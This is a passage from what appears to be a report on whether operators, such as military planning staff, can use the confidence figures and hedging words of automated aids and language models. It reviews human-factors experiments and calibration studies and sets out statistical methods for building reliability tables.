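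The event counts may explain why the results differ from those in Berlin. There, splitting the alarms raised the share of top-level alarms that were true from 43% to 88%, so participants had good reason to act at once on a red light. In the first experiment with pilots, the share rose only from 78% to 81%, and in the second it was 72% with two stages and 71% with three. The third stage therefore gave pilots hardly any new reason to trust the most serious alert. It also triggered amber alerts in some cases that would otherwise have been silent. In the first experiment, pilots were interrupted more often, with alerts per session block rising from 46 to 58.

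The two-stage alert was also already fairly good, because about half of the approaching aircraft were in conflict, so there was less of a cry-wolf effect for a likelihood alert to reduce. The pilots could judge the distance from the traffic display, whereas the students had only a coloured light. Wickens and Colcombe also set the amber level by how close the other aircraft would pass, at three or four miles, so it was partly a measure of distance. All these differences would tend to make a likelihood alert less useful, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

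*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that a graded alarm can even do harm when the system is usually right. Graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with an automatic aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. One version of the aid showed only "Danger" or "Safe". Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when its confidence was lower.

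At 90% reliability, students did better with the two-message version than with the four-message version, but the difference was not significant at 70% or 80%. With four messages at 90% reliability, their average score for telling dangerous bags from safe ones (*d′*, where higher is better) was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid would have scored alone. The doubtful messages may have led students to overrule an aid that was better than they were. However, the study had only 18 usable participants, six at each level of reliability, so one or two people could have shifted an average substantially. The result is a reason to test graded cues on a highly accurate model, but it is too weak to justify rejecting them.

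### Pilots with an icing aid

The experiment closest to the use of a language model involved experienced operators and an aid that gave advice. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a loss of control, but the recoveries are almost opposite, so a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. An aid may also have to infer the ice from its effect on how the aircraft flies, as would the system that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) described.

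In an earlier experiment by Sarter and a colleague, accurate advice from such an aid helped pilots handle icing, but pilots given inaccurate advice did worse than those without the aid. Inaccurate advice did the most harm when it was a command telling the pilot what to do rather than a status report on where the ice was, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether knowing the aid's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to detect icing and help the pilots deal with it. Half the pilots learned only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its confidence, updated continually during the flight.

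The pilots given updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and gave better estimates of the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the icing when it wasn't working. This matters most when the aid or the pilot has misdiagnosed the problem, because a pilot who persists with the wrong recovery may stall.

The comparison is useful because both groups had some information about reliability. An overall figure, like the "always 70%" cue, can't help a pilot decide whether to follow the aid on a particular approach, whereas the updated display gave pilots a reason to treat each piece of advice differently. A change in the display during an approach could also prompt the pilot to reconsider a decision, which a single percentage beside a finished answer cannot do.

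### What the operators knew about the likelihoods

In the alarm experiments, the researchers decided in advance how often each level would be right. They chose the thresholds, or simply the number of true and false alerts, and the computer followed them. What they taught participants about those levels varied a good deal:

| Experiment | How often the levels were right | What participants learned |
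|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and colleagues, four-stage alarm | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 100 practice containers with a sound after every mistake, then the true percentages |
| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | "Conflict" 81%, "maybe" 48% | That the alert could miss conflicts or raise false ones, plus nine minutes of practice |
| Zhou, 90% reliability | "Danger" 89%, "Warning" 43% | The aid's overall reliability, the meaning of each message in words, and ten practice images |

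The group with the most thorough instruction also made the best use of the levels, and the pilots, who had no figures, did not benefit from the levels. This fits the idea that people need to learn how far to trust a likelihood cue, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish it. A fair test would give everyone the same alarm and vary only the instruction.

A fixed label can also easily hide a change in accuracy. Zhou's instructions defined "Danger" the same way for both versions of the aid. But at 70% reliability, "Danger" was right 50% of the time in the two-message version and 69% of the time in the four-message version, because the four-message version labeled the harder cases "Warning" instead.

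The icing aid is a less certain case, because its confidence accompanied advice from a neural network. But pilots who saw the confidence display ended up with a better idea of the aid's accuracy than those who didn't, which would be hard to explain if the display had been badly misleading. So the display's success is evidence for showing operators confidence estimates that are at least roughly right.

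None of these experiments tested a miscalibrated cue. In Berlin, students found in practice that red was nearly always right, and the experimenters then told them it was right 88% of the time, so the practice and the percentages agreed. An officer using an overconfident model might see 90% on the screen when past results, if anyone has recorded them, show 70%. The officer might believe the number, believe the record, settle somewhere in between or stop looking at the number, and we can't predict which from these experiments.

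The 2010 experiment shows that people can learn an accuracy rate from feedback when no number is displayed. After 100 practice containers, participants' estimates rose almost in line with the true share of correct alarms, though they were too low for the 70% and 90% systems and too high for the 10% system. Participants got an error signal after every mistake, answered only one kind of question and used an alarm that never changed, and nothing on the screen contradicted what they were learning.

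## Measuring whether a language model's stated confidence can be used

The Berlin experimenters had built the alarm themselves, so they could tell students that a red light was right 88% of the time. Nobody can look up how often a language model is right when it states 90% confidence. The staff who will use the model have to measure this by asking it questions from their own work and counting how many answers are right at each level of confidence.

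### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from the operators' own work because a model's calibration on one subject does not reliably predict its calibration on another. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties. Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for dermatology to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would have trusted the answers on social and preventive medicine too much.

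For a planning staff, the natural source of test questions is past exercises. Someone collects the questions that officers put to the model, or would have put, and keeps those whose answers a person can now establish, such as how much fuel a brigade held on a given day. The test set should be a random sample of these, because the most interesting questions would probably be harder than the daily work, and models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions.

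Each question also needs a task type, assigned by the staff before the test. The types could include looking up a fact in an order, combining facts from several documents, and doing a calculation. Forecasts need a separate type. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident, and only one beat a forecaster who always gives the base rate. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120, compared with 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh.

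The test should use realistic documents as well as realistic questions. Sánchez ran the same 41 questions twice, first with only the relevant documents in the folder and then with other documents mixed in. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points for all six models, although the fall was clearly more than noise for only two of them. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of 90 or more, it was right 95% of the time with only the relevant documents and 89% of the time with the mixed folder. A staff that tests with only relevant documents may get a reliability table that overstates how accurate the model will be in an exercise.

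### Fixing the model and the prompt

The test has to use the same model version, settings and prompt that the staff will use. Settings matter because many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at standard effort.

The layout of the conversation can matter even more. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were, as a percentage, that the answer was right. Confidence in the same answer was on average 18 points higher when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 2 to 35 points across models. So if an officer pastes an answer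 into a new message and asks how likely it is to be right, a table built from the model's original replies no longer applies.

The prompt should also explain the scale. The ConfidenceBench prompt specifies a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 100 as completely certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Boie and colleagues asked models to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain", so a model could take a high number to mean either high uncertainty or high certainty.

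Some replies won't contain a usable answer or number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make a model that refuses the hard questions look better than it is. The smallest GPT-5 model, Nano, failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Staff questions rarely have four options, so there is no natural guessing rate. It is simpler to count refusals separately and report their share beside the table.

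### Scoring the answers

Someone should write the answer key, including the acceptable forms of each date, unit and name, before the model runs. Whoever marks the answers should not see the confidence figures.

Marking errors can make a model look overconfident. Sánchez audited the automatic grader in the document test and found that accepting equivalent dates, abbreviations and company names would change 46 of almost 1,500 verdicts from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions had answer keys that conflicted with the source documents. A third key required a detail that the question hadn't asked for, so only models that happened to include it got credit. With the original marking, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80 or more. In a provisional re-marking, that share fell to about 50%. Staff who find many confident errors should therefore reread those answers before concluding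 that the model is overconfident.

The reliability table should list confidence bands separately for each task type, with the number of answers in each band. Accuracy in each band should be compared with the band's average confidence, not its midpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the 90 to 100 band had an average confidence of 98.5, so comparing their accuracy with 95 would understate their overconfidence by 3.5 points.

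The staff should also set the edges of the bands before they see any results. Models, like people, tend to round their confidence figures. In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, as were 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many answers will therefore fall exactly on 80 or 90, and moving an edge by one point can shift a large group of them into another band.

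### How many answers a band needs

If 14 of the 20 answers in a band are right, the best estimate of the model's accuracy there is 70%, but the true figure could easily be 50% or 85%. The Wilson interval gives the range. For a band with *n* answers, of which a share *a* are right, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

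For 14 out of 20, it runs from 48% to 85%. When planning a test, a rougher formula is enough. To get a margin of plus or minus *m*, a band needs about

$$n \approx a(1-a)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

| Share of answers right | Answers for ±10 points | Answers for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

Nobody knows in advance what share of a band's answers will be correct, so 100 answers per band is a sensible target. That is enough to tell a band with 90% correct answers from one with 70%, but not from one with 85%.

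The target applies to each band within each task type, and models' answers aren't spread evenly across the bands. With the full folder, only 26 of Fable 5's 118 answers fell in the 80 to 89 band, so collecting 100 in that band would take about 450 questions. Few headquarters have that many questions with known answers, so most will need wider bands, perhaps "90 and above" and "below 90". They could also merge task types, but only if the separate tables look alike.

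Sánchez's 123 answers per model shouldn't be treated as independent, because they came from only 41 questions and the three answers to each question tend to be right or wrong together. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which means drawing 41 questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result using all three answers to each question drawn. This is done thousands of times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of results is reported. The same method gives error margins for ECE and AUROC. Questions that depend on the same fact should also stay together in the draw.

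ECE tends to be too high in small samples because it ignores the sign of each error, so chance differences do not cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence on each of 100 questions would have an ECE of about 0.024 on average. Some of the 0.041 for skin questions may therefore be noise.

AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time makes only about 10 errors in 100 questions, which is too few for a good estimate.

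### A worked case: 87 open conjectures

In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It assigned a probability to each and then tried to settle them all. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities with the results.

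The researchers first removed 13 problems from the list. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and five had faulty statements. The model "solved" two of the faulty ones only because the researchers' version had left out a condition. It solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, and a computer checked the proofs.

The average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The band table shows which bands contained the excess. Its last column gives the Wilson interval for each row.

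| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% | 1–16% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% | 1–25% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% | 6–41% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% | 14–69% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% | 0–79% |

The model is overconfident in every confidence band, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.513. Its Brier score is 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

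The share of problems solved rises from about 5% in the two lowest probability bands to 37.5% in the 0.80s. AUROC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities, is 0.714. The 17 problems given a probability of 0.75 or above included 4 of the 9 solutions, a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done better choosing those than choosing at random.

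The failed attempts suggest why the model's probabilities were much too high but still had some value for ranking the problems. The model often gave a high probability when it found a real feature it could exploit, such as a way to reduce the problem to a simpler one, and problems with such a feature were more likely to be solved. But it treated a plausible reduction as if it were nearly a proof. It reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

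Since the order of the bands is informative, they could be relabelled so that "0.55" becomes 5% and "0.85" becomes 38%. This would cut the Brier score from 0.35 to about 0.08. Nearly all of that improvement comes from learning that the model rarely succeeds, rather than from knowing which problems it rated higher. Someone who ignored the model's probabilities and gave every problem a 10% chance would score 0.09. The relabelled figures would probably also do worse on new problems, because they come from the same 87 problems used to score them.

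Even the ranking is uncertain. The model settled two of the nine conjectures with one argument and another three with closely related arguments, so the nine solutions amount to about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues ran a bootstrap that kept related problems together, on a slightly larger set of 92, the interval for AUROC was 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. They also don't report how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked longer on the problems it rated highly, that could have produced some of the ranking.

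The overconfidence, by contrast, is clear, because the interval for 9 out of 87 runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below 61.7%. A staff with a similar number of test questions could also detect a large calibration gap without knowing whether the cue separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why one correction can't serve every task

The conjectures were extremely hard, and models can be underconfident on easier questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science questions and school reading tests, which were easier.

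Those sets differed in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another one, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each guess. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

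When a language model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, it shows what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, which has been known in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does. As questions get harder, accuracy drops faster than confidence, which leaves the model overconfident. As they get easier, accuracy rises faster and eventually exceeds confidence.

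If a trainer saw the 9-point overall gap and taught staff to subtract 9 points from every figure, the corrected confidence on the hardest LifeEval questions would be 25%, still 16 points too high. On the easiest questions it would be 71.5%, which is 20.5 points too low, compared with 11.5 before the correction. The correction would therefore worsen under-reliance on the questions where the model is most dependable.

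A separate correction for each confidence band has the same weakness if the table mixes tasks. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 50 look-up questions and gets 46 right, then states 80% on 50 questions about enemy intentions and gets 26 right. In the combined table, its 80% answers are right 72% of the time. An officer who learned that figure would trust the look-up answers too little, since 92% were right, and the answers about intentions too much, since only 52% were. The combined figure would also rise in the next exercise if officers asked a larger share of look-up questions, even if the model stayed the same.

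The effect varies a good deal between models. On LifeEval, each 10-point increase in difficulty raised overconfidence by about 7 points for the chat models but by less than 2 for the reasoning models. Current models mostly reason before answering, so the effect may now be smaller, but it hasn't gone away. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had models estimate their chance of completing computing tasks before they started. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. For two much smaller models, overconfidence rose from 22 to 24 points and from 38 to 41. All three lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

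These estimates, like those for the conjectures, were made before the work began. A confidence figure given with a finished answer is a different cue, so staff who use both need a separate table for each.

### New models and new versions

A reliability table also applies only to the model it was measured on. On one of the computing tasks, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

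ConfidenceBench compares 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, are almost impossible to answer without having been there. Random guessing at 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
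|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 77% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 75% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 61% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.344 |

A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about as well as the best models.

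Anthropic's Opus models improved with each release, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, although it was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best. Flash-Lite is smaller and cheaper, so a headquarters that switched from Pro to Flash-Lite to save money would lose most of the value of the confidence figures, even though both models are called "Gemini 3.1". Lower accuracy explains part of the difference in their Brier scores, but Flash-Lite's ECE was also four times as high.

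The companies have released stronger models since. Sánchez gives figures for two from 2026, answering questions with the full folder of documents:

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 89% |
| | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4 | 65% |
| | 60–79 | 5 | 72.0 | 100% |
| | 0–59 | 6 | 42.5 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81% |
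| | 80–89 | 3 | 86.0 | 33% |
| | 60–79 | 2 | 75.0 | 0% |

The two models had almost the same accuracy, but Fable 5's confidence figures would help an officer find many more of the errors. An officer who checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90 would check 37 of Fable 5's 118 answers and find 14 of its 23 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the officer would check only 5 answers and find 4 of the 26 errors. The sample is small and the marking imperfect, so the exact counts could change, but GPT-5.6 Sol's figures clearly give an officer little help in deciding which answers to check.

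Both models already have successors, and their tables may not apply to the new versions. Asking a new model how capable it is won't help either. In a quick experiment described in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) had recent models estimate their own scores on an index of general ability. They guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smallest tier. Estimating general ability is different from stating confidence in a single answer, but the result is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

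### Asking the same question several times

Stated confidence used to be a very weak guide to which answers were right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 older models. The models' average confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

An alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. Models generate text partly at random, so a model with no firm basis for an answer may give a different one each time. If 12 of 20 answers are the same diagnosis, agreement is 60%.

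Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared the two cues on 94 multiple-choice cases, asking each model 20 times. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the agreement on an answer by the average confidence the model gave it. If 12 of 20 replies choose the same answer with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score is 0.6 × 80, or 48. The table shows AUROC for each cue and the average time per case:

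| Model | Stated confidence, first reply | Agreement, 20 replies | Combined, 20 replies | Time for 1 reply | Time for 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 55 s | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 71 s | 16 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 29 s | 5 min |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 6 s | 1 min |

Agreement turned a nearly useless cue into a good one for Gemini 3 Pro but made little difference for the other three models. With 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so the small differences in the table are not meaningful.

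The combined score was the only cue that did better than chance for all four models, and it had a lower ECE than stated confidence for each one. For GPT-5, ECE was 0.098 with the combined score and 0.176 with stated confidence. But the researchers devised the score on the same cases they tested it on, which tends to make a method look better than it is, and they note that ECE is unstable with so few cases. The score needs to be tested on new questions before a staff relies on it.

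The main drawback of using agreement is the extra computing. Ten replies were about enough to give stable results, but a customer charged by the amount of text would pay about ten times as much as for one reply. GPT-5 used roughly 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per case instead of 6,300. Running the ten requests at the same time would shorten the wait without lowering the cost. Stated confidence adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

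Agreement is also harder to count outside a multiple-choice test. The replies "six days" and "144 hours" agree, but "six days" and "six days if the resupply arrives" may not, and a person or another program has to judge whether they do. A staff could reasonably collect ten replies to each question during the test, compare the AUROC of the two cues, and collect repeated answers in daily work only if agreement has a clearly higher AUROC. Even then, it could collect them only for the few questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

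Neither cue is likely to expose an error that the model makes every time. In the ultrasound cases, the models mostly repeated their answers, including the wrong ones. Training a model to give better confidence figures may not solve this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently the models gave the same answer, so a repeated error still got a high figure. If an out-of-date order in the folder gives the wrong load limit for a bridge, a model may report that limit ten times out of ten with 95% confidence. The officer will find the mistake only by checking the order against a newer source.

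## Measuring whether a language model's hedges can be used

A model usually answers in prose unless someone asks for a percentage, and the only sign of doubt may be a word like "probably" in "the bridge will probably take the tank transporters". An officer can use that word as a guide only if the model uses it for roughly the same degree of doubt each time and the officer reads it the way the model uses it. A reliability table for stated confidence doesn't test either condition, so the staff have to test the words separately.

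### Whether a model uses a phrase consistently

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the first condition on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They did not require a model to use words as people do, since a model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was nearly sure would still give a usable cue once readers learned the pattern.

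To estimate the confidence behind a phrase, they put the same question to the model several more times. Another model then judged how many of the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. If two out of ten did, the confidence behind that sentence was 80%. The value of a phrase is the average over all the sentences that contain it:

$$V = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(1 - \frac{k_s}{K}\right)$$

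Here *S* is the number of sentences with the phrase, *K* is the number of new answers, and *k_s* is the number of those answers that contradict sentence *s*. Liu and Cohan left out phrases that a model used fewer than ten times and counted "no hedge" as a separate phrase.

The values held up fairly well within one set of questions. When the researchers took values from one part of a set and applied them to the rest, the values differed from the confidence behind each new sentence by an average of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When they applied the values to a different set, the average error was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26.

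Difficulty explains part of the shift. On harder questions a model's repeated answers agree less, so the value of each phrase tends to fall. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy across sets was 0.6 or higher. A "probably" that an officer has learned to trust on look-up questions may therefore have a much lower value on a forecast.

A trainer might hope that at least the order of the phrases survives, with "almost certainly" always above "probably" and "probably" above "possibly". At first it seemed to. For 11 of the models, the rank correlation between sets was at least 0.68, where 1 means an identical order. But much of that stability came from the sentences with no hedge. Liu and Cohan removed them and calculated the correlation again:

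| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Apart from the smallest Qwen model, these models separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones much more reliably than they separated one hedge from another. An operator will probably learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

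A model can also have a low error when its hedges are of little use. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 8 points within a set and 12 across sets, but its phrases hardly differed in value. Their spread was about 8% of their average, so if the average were 90%, a typical phrase would be within about 7 points of it. These phrases are stable for the same reason that always saying "70%" is well calibrated, and they are almost as unhelpful for deciding what to check.

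### Whether hedged answers are wrong more often

Liu and Cohan's values measure how far a model agrees with itself, and a model can repeat a mistake every time. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with the right answers instead. They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences, so that it could turn any hedge into a confidence figure, and then calculated AUROC. They asked each question plainly and again with an instruction to hedge when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, some of the results were:

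| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, with instruction | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With a plain question, hedges from most of these models were close to useless. An instruction to hedge made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges a good cue but barely improved GPT-5's. Stated confidence was the better cue for GPT-5 but no better than chance for Claude Sonnet 4, so a staff can't assume that either hedges or stated confidence will be better in general. The figures slightly overstate how useful the hedges are, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, and an officer needs no training to notice "I don't know". All these models now have successors, but an instruction to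 hedge is still part of the prompt, so a staff that adds one has to test the hedges again.

### Putting a known probability into words

Sometimes a model has to describe another system's forecast. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities clustered around a known value, some lists more tightly than others. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

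The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its stronger words matched higher numbers, and deducted points for words it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and chose the same words every time it saw the same forecast. On certainty it scored 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Supplying the two key figures directly didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic. The low scores depend partly on defining certainty by the sample size behind the forecast. When the researchers used the forecast's spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

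If a river has a 60% chance of flooding and the forecast deserves 90% confidence, GPT-5.4 would probably choose a suitable word for the chance of flooding but not for the confidence. Its perfect consistency does not make its confidence wording informative, because a model that always writes "somewhat certain" is also perfectly consistent.

### Training a model to hedge

Developers can also train a model to match its hedges to its uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues did this with three small open models in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how much each answer agreed with the others. They then added hedges from a fixed table, such as "possible" for agreement of 40 to 55% and "very likely" for 80 to 90%, and trained the models on the hedged answers.

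The score measures how closely the wording matched the agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Training on examples that placed the hedge within the sentence raised the models' scores from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Asking the untrained models to express uncertainty had raised scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points after training in the one model checked.

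The experiment covered only short factual answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to other models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* and found that its benefits were mostly confined to questions like those in the training data. The method also cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%. Their own method first trains a model to give each sentence a confidence score. The model is rewarded for matching the score to the agreement among its answers, and also for correctly judging how well it has matched them. Another model then turns the scores into hedges. Two small models trained this way, without losing accuracy, averaged 0.82 and 0.83 over ten tasks on a refined version of the same scale, compared with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5.

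Both groups warn that a faithfully trained model can still be wrong without hedging, as when it repeats the same mistake every time.

The trained hedges can also be hard to interpret. When asked who directed a film, one of Eikema and colleagues' models replied that it was "unlikely" that a certain person had. The model was giving its best guess with low confidence, but most people would read the sentence as a denial. The same model marked over half of its answers on the main test "impossible" or "almost impossible". An officer who read "it is unlikely that the bridge carries 70 tonnes" would look for another route, even though the model's best guess was that the bridge could carry that weight.

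### How differently people read the same word

Even if a model used its hedges with perfect consistency, readers would need to agree on what the words mean. In studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The paper also reports that people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or has severe consequences. A reader may therefore take "likely" to mean a higher probability when it describes an ambush than when it describes a late fuel delivery.

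Experts also disagree about what hedges mean. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, members of the public interpreted "likely" as anything from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The two groups' averages were close, so an instructor who looked only at the class average would miss the disagreement.

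According to reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to give a word a similar meaning from one occasion to the next, although other studies dispute this. Two officers could therefore work together for months without finding out that one consistently reads "likely" as 55% and the other as 80%.

### The vocabulary of US intelligence analysts

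Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on how to convey uncertainty to readers. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls an estimate of whether the Soviet Union would attack, and describes the analysts' duty to choose language that would convey their exact judgement to the reader. Agencies still published estimates without explaining their confidence language, including the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress later required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive implemented this requirement.

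The version now in force is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.) When analysts express likelihood in words, they must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
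| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

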